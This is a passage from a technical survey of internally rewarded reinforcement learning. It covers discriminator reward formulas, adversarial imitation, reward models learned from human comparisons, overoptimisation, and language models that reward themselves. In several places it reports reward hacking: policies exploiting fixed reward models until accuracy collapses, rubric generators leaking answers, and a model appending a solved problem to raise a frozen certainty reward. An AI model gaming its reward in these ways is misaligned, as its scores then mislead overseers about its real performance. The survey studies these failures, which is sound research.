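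The linear reward is also easier to use because it doesn't need DISDAIN's extra discriminators, tuned bonus weight or separate value function for the bonus. DISDAIN trained two discriminators in the four rooms and 40 on Atari games, with the bonus weight tuned to 10 and 180 respectively. The separate value function slowed learning and made results vary more between runs. However, DISDAIN has passed a much wider test on 57 Atari games, where Li and colleagues did not try their formula.

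They ran each experiment three times, with different random seeds. That is few for a system in which an unlucky start can leave both networks stuck. Strouse and colleagues used 20 seeds in the four rooms. The difference between the clipped logarithmic and linear rewards in the four rooms is probably too large to be an accident of three runs, but three runs give little basis for ranking methods with similar scores, such as DISDAIN and the linear reward.

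The clipping result is also hard to explain by the size of the penalties alone. Clipping removed penalties of at most 0.008, less than a hundredth of the maximum reward, yet it added 23 skills. The sign of the reward may matter more, because an agent that always heads for the highest estimated value will avoid a place with even a slightly negative reward if somewhere else offers zero.

### Where the noise does not average out

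Li and colleagues measured the discriminator's errors on one task, found them roughly symmetric around zero, and assumed the same for the other tasks. The assumption is least plausible in skill discovery. In the earlier example of a door that only skill 5 uses, an untrained discriminator outputs 1/128 where the oracle posterior is 1, an error of −0.992. The error will have the same sign on every visit until the discriminator learns, so averaging over visits doesn't remove it.

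The linear formula prevents an inaccurate discriminator from adding a large penalty, but it does not fix this pessimistic exploration, because the reward beyond the door is still zero instead of 0.992.

Errors can also be too large for the expansion to be accurate. With a posterior of 0.02 and errors of ±0.019, the approximate formula predicts an average logarithmic error of −0.45, but the true value is −1.16. The approximation understates the damage, which strengthens the case against the unclipped logarithm. With this posterior, errors larger than 0.02 can't be symmetric, because a probability can't fall below zero.

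Clipping introduces its own bias. If a view reveals nothing about which of ten digits is present, the posterior equals the prior of 0.1. If the discriminator outputs 0.15 or 0.05 with equal probability, the linear rewards are +0.05 and −0.05, which average zero. Clipping changes them to +0.05 and 0, which average 0.025, so the policy is rewarded on average for choosing an uninformative view. The zero-bias result holds for the linear reward before clipping but fails after clipping when the posterior is close to the prior, as it often is in untrained systems.

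The same problem is worse for the clipped logarithmic reward. In this example it averages 0.20 nats, about 9 per cent of its maximum, compared with about 3 per cent for the clipped linear reward.

This upward bias may help. The discriminator's errors tend to be largest in unfamiliar states and to shrink with training, so clipping works somewhat like an exploration bonus that fades over time. Like DISDAIN's bonus, this one is zero if the untrained discriminator gives every skill the same probability. No experiment has tested whether this effect accounts for the 23 extra skills.

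Overconfident discriminators are a further problem. Averaged over episodes, the logarithmic reward is highest when the discriminator outputs the true posterior, but the linear reward is not. The table extends the earlier comparison for a glimpse at the left edge, where the true posterior for the more likely digit is 0.9.

| Probability given to the likelier digit | Average logarithmic reward (nats) | Average linear reward | With clipping |
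|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 (true posterior) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Overconfidence in the discriminator lowers the average logarithmic reward but raises the average linear reward. A policy trained on the linear reward can therefore increase its reward by steering towards observations on which the discriminator is overconfident. The discriminator still trains on the log loss, which corrects overconfidence as more data come in, so this is mainly a risk while the discriminator is learning or when it has memorised a small set of images.

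### The formula changes what the policy prefers

Li and colleagues consider it reasonable to change the formula as long as the best possible outcome stays the same. Both formulas give the maximum reward when every label can be identified with certainty from its trajectory. But this is often impossible, and the formulas can then rank policies differently.

Suppose there are ten equally likely labels. Policy A always narrows them down to two. Policy B identifies the label half the time and gets no information about it the other half.

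| Policy | Average logarithmic reward (nats) | Average linear reward | Chance of naming the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ | 0.40 | 50% |
| B | $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 \approx 1.15$ | 0.45 | 55% |

Even with a perfect discriminator and no noise, the logarithmic reward favours A and the linear reward favours B. B is the better choice for reading digits because it names more of them correctly. If a discriminator picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities, $q$ would be its chance of being right. The linear reward is therefore the average accuracy reward of such a discriminator, minus the prior, which is why it favours B. Unlike the accuracy reward, it increases when $q$ rises from 0.51 to 0.99.

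Skill discovery shows the same effect in a different form. If each skill always ends in the same state, and $K$ skills share a state, the oracle posterior for each of them is $1/K$. Together they contribute exactly 1 to the total of the posteriors, however large $K$ is. The average linear reward is thus

$$\frac{\text{number of occupied end states} - 1}{128},$$

and it simply counts end states. In the four rooms, suppose that 102 skills each have their own state and the other 26 all crowd into the last one. The linear reward is the same as for the arrangement in pairs, about 0.80, although the effective number of skills falls from 98 to 66. The logarithmic reward would prefer the pairs.

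This offers another explanation for the four-room result, one that doesn't involve noise. If a skill that shares its end state with three others moved to a state of its own, its logarithmic reward would rise from 3.47 to 4.85 nats, a factor of 1.4, while its linear reward would rise from 0.24 to 0.99, a factor of 4.1. Relative to what the skill already earns, the linear formula therefore gives it a much larger incentive to leave a crowded state. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of this incentive from that of the reduction in noise. An experiment could do so by training with both formulas on the oracle posterior, which can be calculated exactly in a grid of 104 states.

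Li and colleagues also connect the linear reward to information theory, through the $\chi^2$ divergence. Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it measures how far two distributions differ. Applied to labels and trajectories, it compares their actual joint distribution with the one they would have if they were unrelated:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_y \frac{p(y \mid \tau)^2}{p(y)}\right] - 1.$$

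With $N$ equally likely labels, $p(y) = 1/N$, and the right-hand side equals $N$ times the average linear reward under a perfect discriminator. So maximising the linear reward maximises this divergence, just as maximising the logarithmic reward maximises mutual information.

The derivation requires a uniform prior, because otherwise the factor $1/p(y)$ gives more weight to rare labels. The prior in the cube-counting task isn't uniform, since a count of zero is several times as common as a count of six. The linear reward is still a sensible measure there, because its average is the expected increase in $\sum_y p(y \mid \tau)^2$ from its value before the observation. This increase is never negative, and is called the reduction in Gini impurity in work on decision trees. To recover the $\chi^2$ divergence with unequal priors, the designer would have to divide each reward by $p(y)$. Clipping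 the reward also breaks its exact correspondence with the $\chi^2$ divergence.

A similar choice arises when a language model trains on questions of different difficulty. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that common training methods maximise different increasing functions of the probability of a correct answer. Plain reinforcement learning maximises the probability itself, averaged over questions, while a method that samples repeatedly until it finds correct answers maximises something close to its logarithm. Raising the success rate on a hard question from 1 to 2 per cent increases the logarithm by 0.69, compared with 0.18 for raising it from 50 to 60 per cent on an easier question. The linear objective ranks the two improvements in the opposite order, with increases of 0.01 and 0.1.

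### Limits and later uses

In the doctoral dissertation *Active Vision for Embodied Agents Using Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2024) traces the work to the difficulty of training the robot that looks for hidden objects. Li attributes the instability to noisy rewards and insufficient observations. An observation is insufficient if it doesn't contain enough information to determine the label, as when the robot stops before it can see behind a large cube. The clipped linear reward directly addresses only the noise, but it can improve the observations indirectly by helping the policy learn. The analysis covers only discriminators that choose among classes.

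Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) later adopted the linear formula directly in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, where they trained game-playing agents to follow written instructions. A vision-language model compared the agent's behaviour with the instruction and gave a higher reward the more similar they were. These rewards were often misleading because the model tended to give high scores to behaviour that did the right things in the wrong order, or only the first half of them. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned to collect reward with easy movements in roughly the right direction. Their remedy, BIMI, turns the similarity score into a yes-or-no signal and adds a mutual-information term. They use the linear form for this term because it is more stable.

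They argue that undeserved rewards do more harm than missing ones. In their analysis, an undeserved reward makes a state look closer to the goal than it is, which loosens a mathematical guarantee on the final policy, while a missing reward leaves the guarantee intact. They also trained agents with artificial errors of each kind, and the undeserved rewards reduced the final score more. Clipping removes errors that make a reward negative and keeps those that make it positive, so by their argument it keeps the more harmful kind.

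The argument applies only partly to a discriminator that trains alongside the policy. Huang and colleagues prepared their reward model in advance with recordings of expert play, so visits by the new policy don't necessarily correct it. In IRRL, an undeserved reward attracts the policy, and the extra visits give the discriminator the data it needs to correct the mistake. An undeserved penalty persists because it keeps the policy away. The same reasoning motivates DISDAIN, and it suggests that clipping is safer when the discriminator keeps learning.

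A very similar formula appeared in the training of language models. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, let a model write out its reasoning and then measured how probable the model found the reference answer. The reward is

$$\hat{r} = \text{clip}(0, 1, r - r'),$$

where $r$ is the average probability of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) after the reasoning, and $r'$ is the same average without any reasoning. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. The score without reasoning plays the part of the prior, and the formula again subtracts it and removes negative values.

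Dropping the subtraction reduced scores from 55.4 to 52.7 on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5 to 54.1 on the mathematics benchmark Minerva. Since $r'$ is the same for every attempt at a question, it would cancel out in a method that compares attempts with their group average. Any gain there would have to come from clipping, which gives the same reward to all attempts that make the answer less likely.

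The choice between an average and a product of token probabilities mattered far more. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. With a reward based on the product, the scores fell to 33.5 and 34.2. Yu and colleagues prefer the average because a tiny change in a small probability should not dominate the reward, which is much the same reason that Li and colleagues prefer the linear formula. But the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a reward linear in that probability would use the product. The two papers therefore support different forms of linearity, since Li and colleagues apply it to the probability of a single label and Yu and colleagues to the probability of each token.

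Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared the probability of the whole reference answer with its logarithm as rewards. They trained two language models, each with about three billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers. The table gives results for the logarithmic reward first and the probability reward second. "Best guess" means that the model always picks its most probable next token, and "random draw" means that it picks tokens according to their probabilities. Perplexity falls as the model assigns higher probability to the correct answers, so lower is better.

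| Model and problems | Correct, best guess (%) | Correct, random draw (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 43.3 / 44.2 | 34.7 / 41.4 | 2.2 / 7.1 |
| Qwen, MATH | 56.8 / 56.5 | 44.2 / 53.3 | 1.6 / 5.9 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 32.4 / 31.8 | 18.0 / 28.5 | 2.3 / 10.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 37.9 / 38.7 | 25.8 / 36.8 | 1.8 / 15.3 |

These results are averages over two seeds. The formulas perform about equally when the model gives its best guess, but the probability reward does better with random draws and much worse on perplexity. Raising the right answer's probability from 0 to 0.01 barely changes the probability reward but greatly changes the logarithmic one. Models trained on the logarithm therefore keep some probability on every plausible answer, so their random draws are correct less often.

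The perplexity result doesn't apply directly to Li and colleagues' experiments. In the language-model experiments, a single network generates the reasoning and scores the answer, so the reward formula also affects the probabilities. In IRRL as Li and colleagues define it, the discriminator is trained on the log loss whichever formula is used to reward the policy.

The reward formulas differ more on long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.3, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-52}$, and even a huge proportional improvement leaves the probability reward at practically zero. On mathematical proofs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the probability reward left perplexity unchanged, at 3.62 for Llama and 3.27 for Qwen, while the logarithmic reward lowered it to 3.04 and 2.77. The linear reward barely changes when probabilities are small, which protects it from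 errors in those probabilities but also means that real progress there has little effect on the reward.

Even so, training with the log-probability reward did not teach the models to reason about proofs. Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, and the results matched those of ordinary training on the answers without reasoning. Before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the correct answer, so the reward favoured shorter reasoning. The probability reward showed no such correlation, because small probabilities all gave rewards close to zero. Penalising short reasoning prevented the collapse in length but made the results worse.

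## Reward models learned from human demonstrations and comparisons

The language models in the previous experiments could learn only from questions with a reference answer. For many tasks, such as doing a backflip or giving advice, nobody can write one. People can still demonstrate good behaviour or pick the better of two attempts, and a reward model can learn from either.

### Imitation with a discriminator

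The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Small errors lead the policy into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes larger errors. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a reward that explains the demonstrations, but many such algorithms must solve a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust that reward.

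Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained the reward and the policy side by side instead. Their method, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts and produces pairs of states and actions.
2. A discriminator $D(s,a)$ trains to estimate the probability that a pair came from the policy and not from the demonstrator.
3. The policy takes a small step towards higher reward, where the reward is $-\ln D(s,a)$.

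Suppose a pair makes up 3 per cent of the policy's steps and 1 per cent of the demonstrator's. The best possible discriminator outputs 0.75 for it, and the reward is 0.29. If the shares are reversed, it outputs 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The policy therefore learns to do less of what it does too often and more of what it does too rarely. Once the shares match everywhere, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, describes this equilibrium. Every step then earns 0.69, so the reward no longer favours any action.

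Successful adversarial imitation leaves the discriminator guessing whether a state–action pair came from the policy or the demonstrator, whereas successful training in digit reading and skill discovery leaves it nearly certain of the label. Ho and Ermon show that their method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's and the demonstrator's distributions of pairs. If a pair is equally likely to come from either source, this divergence is, up to a constant factor, the mutual information between the source and the pair. Adversarial imitation thus minimises the kind of quantity that skill discovery maximises.

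An inaccurate discriminator's average logarithmic score is still a lower bound on the mutual information, but lowering that bound doesn't guarantee that the information falls. The policy may have found behaviour that the discriminator misjudges, so the discriminator has to keep learning. Unfamiliar behaviour also tends to receive a high reward. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for the policy's usual clumsy movements and 0.5 for something it has never seen, the new movement receives a reward of 0.69 instead of 0.11. In skill discovery, by contrast, an untrained discriminator tends to discourage novelty.

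Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained on the real task reward. On the humanoid task, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching with a simple arm. GAIL used few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the simulated environment, about as much as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the real reward.

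Roboticists use the same idea as a "motion prior". A discriminator rewards the robot for movements that resemble recorded motion, and the designer adds this reward to one for the task, such as walking at a given speed. *Versatile Skill Control*, which also described the "dead loop" in skill discovery, aims for movements that are hard to tell from the recordings but easy to tell from one another.

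Researchers have since applied adversarial imitation to language model agents. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) uses it where no program can check whether the agent succeeded. In each round, the reward model trains to distinguish expert demonstrations from the behaviour of all the agent's past versions, and the agent then trains on the updated reward. If the reward model trained only on the latest version's behaviour, it could stop penalising earlier mistakes, and the agent could return to them.

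### Turning comparisons into a reward

Learning from demonstrations doesn't work when a person can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons instead. A person watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, judged them equally good, or declined to compare them.

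The reward model $\hat{r}$ gives each step of a clip a number. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 to derive scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work in a similar way. Training minimises the log loss, $-\ln \hat{P}$, where $\hat{P}$ is the probability the model gives to the choice the person made.

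Suppose the reward model gives one backflip a total reward of 2 and another a total of 1. It then predicts with probability 0.73 that a person will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the first and 1.31 if they prefer the second. If they prefer the second, a gradient step raises the second total and lowers the first. The gradient on each total is proportional to 0.73 in that case and to 0.27 if they prefer the first, so unexpected answers change the model more.

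The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This lowers the prediction of 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction above 0.05, so a single careless answer can produce a loss of at most about 3.

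### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts and trains on the current predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

Each process passes its output to the next, and the updated reward model goes back to the policy. Because the reward kept changing, the researchers chose policy-gradient methods, which had worked with changing rewards before. In the Atari games, they also trained the reward model on clips of random play before the policy started learning, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model. They foresaw that an untrained policy and an untrained reward model can keep each other from improving.

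The program trained three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. The program used these differences only to choose clips, whereas DISDAIN, the skill-discovery method that trains several discriminators, rewards the policy when its discriminators disagree.

With 700 human comparisons, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips without a hand-written reward, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

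The experiment most relevant to internal rewards varied only when the comparisons were collected, either throughout training or only at the beginning. Collecting them only at the beginning worked poorly. In the tennis-like game Pong, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on forever. This is probably because a beginner loses many points and scores few, so early clips give the reward model many examples of losing but little evidence about winning. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy learns. The test used simulated answers based on the game's true score, so inconsistent human judges can't explain the failure.

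### Why language-model training froze the reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A reward model was trained on these rankings, and its output was then used as the reward for training the language model. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

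In the standard version of this method, developers train the reward model first and keep it fixed while they train the policy, mostly for practical reasons. People take far longer to compare two long answers than to compare two-second clips, and a language model can write thousands of answers in the time a person takes to judge one. Separate stages also let developers test the reward model before using it, and a fixed reward makes the policy's training easier to reproduce and debug.

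A fixed reward model has seen only certain kinds of answers, so developers discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point. They subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a saved copy of an earlier model, usually the one training started from. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

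If the saved model gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them a point higher, then $\beta = 0.5$ makes that answer about 7 times as probable as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes about 22,000 times as probable. A large $\beta$ limits how much a mistaken score changes the policy, but the penalty doesn't correct the mistake, and it limits real improvements equally.

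### Whether human feedback counts as internal reward

Li and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of IRRL, citing both Christiano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues. Their definition includes it when the reward model and policy are trained concurrently, but not when the reward model is frozen.

Some developers repeat the whole sequence, collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and then training a new reward model. The reward is fixed within each round, but over many rounds it depends on what the policy has learned. This is a slow form of IRRL, much like the alternating schedule that Gregor and colleagues used to stabilise skill discovery.

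Even the concurrent version fits the rest of the theory loosely, because the theory assumes a known label for every episode. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1 per cent of the behaviour, so most rewards went to behaviour with no label. The policy trains on the score $\hat{r}$ itself, and the comparison probability appears only in the reward model's loss, so there is no obvious place for the clipped linear formula, which needs the probability of a known label and its prior. Li and colleagues did not test the formula on human feedback, so their results give little evidence about whether it would help there.

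### The cost of a fixed reward model

Christiano and colleagues' Pong player shows the problem in a single game. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it systematically in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on comparisons labeled by the gold model. They trained policies on the proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

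The gold score first rose and then fell as training on the proxy continued, which they called *overoptimisation*. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the gain is back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the score peaks at a distance of 2.7 and all the improvement has gone by 7.4. Whatever the constants, a policy that moves $e \approx 2.7$ times as far as the best stopping point ends up no better than where it started.

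*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

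The decline can be much steeper than in this example. Hong and colleagues, who developed Cooper, trained small language models on 10,000 mathematics problems with a fixed reward model whose inputs were the question, the reference answer and the language model's attempt. Around step 120, the average reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58 per cent to below 52. The final policy scored 29.7 per cent on MATH500, compared with 54.6 per cent before reinforcement learning. When the reward model kept learning, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose to 58.1 per cent.

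The fixed reward model had judged 89.4 per cent of answers correctly on a separate test, better than larger models built for the same job. The version that kept learning stayed at about 89.7 per cent, so retraining prevented the collapse while hardly changing average accuracy. During training, a policy generates whatever earns the most reward, including odd answers that don't appear in benchmarks of ordinary answers. The weak KL penalty on the policy, with a coefficient of only 0.001, may also have contributed to the collapse. Hong and colleagues don't report how the fixed reward model would have done with a stronger penalty.

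### Labels for a reward model that keeps learning

A reward model that learns throughout training keeps needing new labels, which people are too slow to supply. Cooper gets its labels from a rule-based checker instead and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to them, so it works only where such a checker exists.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, wanted a reward for each part of a solution. A *process reward model*, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, scores every step of the reasoning, and training one normally requires a label for every step. Their method, PRIME, needs only a label for the final answer. Its reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for the token $y_t$ is

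$$r(y_t) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, if the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the token's reward is $0.05 \ln 2$, or about 0.035. The sum of these rewards over all tokens is a score for the whole answer. A sigmoid turns that score into a predicted probability that the answer is correct, and training minimizes the log loss between this prediction and the checker's label of correct or incorrect.

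By default, PRIME's reward model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every token's reward is zero at first. The policy also receives the checker's verdict on the final answer, and can learn from that until the token rewards become informative. This avoids the misleading early rewards found in other internally rewarded systems. After 240 training steps, PRIME's average over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks was 41.0 per cent, up from 28.8 per cent before training. Training on the verdict alone reached 36.9 per cent.

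That comparison measures the value of token rewards, not of retraining. Cui and colleagues also tried different reward models. The fresh copy that learned during training did best, ahead of those first trained on extra answers. They consider continued updates essential to the method.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, combined an outcome label with the reward model's own votes. Their agents operate a computer or play a text game about household chores. After each attempt, a language model judges every step three times, answering +1 or −1. If $O$ is +1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, the policy's reward for the step is

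$$R = O + \tfrac{1}{3}(S_1 + S_2 + S_3),$$

where $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the votes. Each vote also earns a reward of its own, $R \times S_j$, on which the reward model trains. Suppose the attempt failed and the votes were +1, +1 and −1. Then $R = -0.67$, the two favourable votes earn −0.67 and the unfavourable one earns +0.67, so the reward model learns to think less of that step.

The outcome therefore outweighs the majority in a split vote. The reward model learns nothing from a unanimous vote, because its training compares the three votes with one another. When Wang, Xie and colleagues gave the votes four times as much weight in the reward model's training, the majority could outweigh the outcome. The reward model then became better at judging single steps (57.4 per cent correct instead of 55.5) and worse at predicting whether the attempt would succeed (60.2 instead of 62.4).

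Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, did without outcome labels altogether. Their system, EvoLM, trains a rubric generator, which writes marking criteria for each question. A small language model, frozen throughout, applies the criteria and gives the answer a mark. Training alternates in blocks of 50 steps:

1. The policy learns from the marks while the rubric generator stays fixed.
2. The rubric generator learns while the policy stays fixed. A rubric earns more reward the further apart it places the marks of a better and a worse answer.

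EvoLM can pair a current answer with one the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier and treat the newer one as better. By default, the same network writes both the answers and the rubrics, so the system resembles models that score their own output.

### How much retraining adds

The table gives average scores, in per cent, for policies trained with either a fixed reward model or one that kept learning. For EvoLM, "fixed" means the rubric generator finished training before the policy's training began.

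| System and task | Fixed | Still learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper, mathematics, Qwen model | 29.2 | 58.0 |
| Cooper, mathematics, Llama model | 24.8 | 42.7 |
| RLAnything, household text game | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| RLAnything, computer use | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| RLAnything, programming (LiveBench) | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| EvoLM, twelve benchmarks | 68.3 | 69.3 |

Hong and colleagues print 38.91 for the first entry, but the five scores behind it average 29.17.

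Cooper's gains over a fixed reward model are large because training collapsed when that model was the policy's only source of reward. A policy trained directly on the rule-based checker, with no learned reward model, reached 57.5 and 42.2 per cent. Cooper beats that policy by only about half a percentage point and requires training a second model.

In RLAnything's agent tasks, the policy received the outcome reward whether the reward model was fixed or retrained, which probably explains why the version with the fixed model improved steadily instead of collapsing. The gain from retraining is clearest in the text game. On computer use, the gain was 1.3 points, or three tasks out of 230, and on types of task left out of training it was 0.2 points. RLAnything's larger headline gains also include what the policy learned with a fixed reward model and the benefit of adjusting task difficulty.

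Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained agents on the improved reward model's votes alone, and these did better than agents trained on outcomes alone. Step-by-step votes can evidently be more informative than a single outcome at the end, but the reward model had learned to give those votes with the help of outcomes.

Li, Xin and colleagues compare EvoLM with a policy trained with a leading conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single score. That reward model was by far the best at picking the better of two answers in standard tests, yet the policy trained with it averaged 59.7 per cent, 9.6 points below EvoLM. They attribute the gap to overoptimisation, which a reward that adapts to the policy can avoid.

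EvoLM's other results suggest that most of its advantage over the conventional reward model comes from using written criteria, and little from adaptation. Rubrics from an untrained generator, which didn't adapt, like the conventional model, gave 67.5 per cent. Training the generator first and then freezing it gave up to 68.3. Joint training added the last point, but part of that may come from the pairs of old and new answers, which are available only when the policy is changing. When both versions used the same kind of training pairs, joint training gained 0.6 points in one case and 0.3 in the other. Changing how often training alternates moved the average by up to 1.4 points.

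### When both models drift

Retraining a reward model corrects only the errors that the new labels expose. Cooper makes all its incorrect examples by rewriting correct answers, so if the policy found a very different way to exploit the reward model, there might be no incorrect example like it. The experiments show that the method prevented the collapse, but not exactly how.

Errors in the rewards for single steps can also add up. If a reward model scores a certain kind of step 0.1 too high, ten such steps add an undeserved 1 to the total reward, as much as many checkers give for a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called PURE that transforms the step rewards before using them, so that a few wrongly high ones have less effect.

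EvoLM has to reward its rubric generator for using a format that the judging model can read. Without this reward, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85 per cent to 23 per cent. In mathematics, the rubrics came to include the expected answer, such as an area of 144, so even a small judging model could mark by matching numbers. If the generator's answer is wrong, the policy is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

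Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. This could happen in EvoLM, which pairs new answers with old ones. If the policy's answers grow longer without getting better, the rubric generator can earn reward by writing criteria that favour length, and the policy then learns to write even longer answers. GAIL's discriminator compares the policy with fixed recordings, so the policy loses reward if it drifts away from them. In EvoLM the standard of comparison changes with the policy, and only a test from outside the loop would show that the answers had stopped improving.

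## Language models that reward themselves

EvoLM can use one network to write both answers and rubrics, but it still trains that network to write rubrics that separate better answers from worse ones. Some methods skip this training and reward a language model based on its certainty, the agreement among its answers, or the score it gives its own work. The same weights then serve as both policy and reward model, so every update to the policy also changes the reward. Unless the designer adds labels, nothing in training makes the reward more accurate.

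### Certainty as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, trained language models on self-certainty alone and called the method Intuitor. The measure is the one that the household robot used, with the model's vocabulary $V$ in place of the robot's 20 actions and an average over all the tokens of the answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$\text{SC}(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v \in V} \ln\big(|V|\,\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

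Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the answer has two. For the first token, the model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.43. For the second they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives 2.08. The reward is the average, 1.25.

Other methods reward low entropy instead, and the two measures behave differently when the model is nearly certain. If the second set of probabilities sharpens to 0.997 and three values of 0.001, entropy falls only from 0.17 to 0.02 nats, but self-certainty rises from 2.08 to 3.80. Self-certainty has no upper limit, and most of it comes from tokens that the model would almost never choose.

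Intuitor samples seven answers to each problem, scores each answer's self-certainty and uses GRPO to make the higher-scoring ones more probable. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, after training on the 7,500 problems in the MATH collection with each of three rewards.

| Test | Before training | Correct answers | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
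| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval (predicting program output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

A model rewarded for self-certainty did nearly as well in mathematics as one rewarded for correct answers, and better in programming, which was not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming gains to longer reasoning, since the model began to explain its approach before writing code.

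"Learning to Reason without External Rewards" tested two versions of a reward based on a model's certainty. In the first, the reward was how certain a frozen copy of the original model was about the answers of the model being trained. Near update 100, the model in training learned to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. In the second, the reward was the current model's own certainty, and training stayed stable. The paper concludes that a reward that changes with the model being trained prevents this exploitation.

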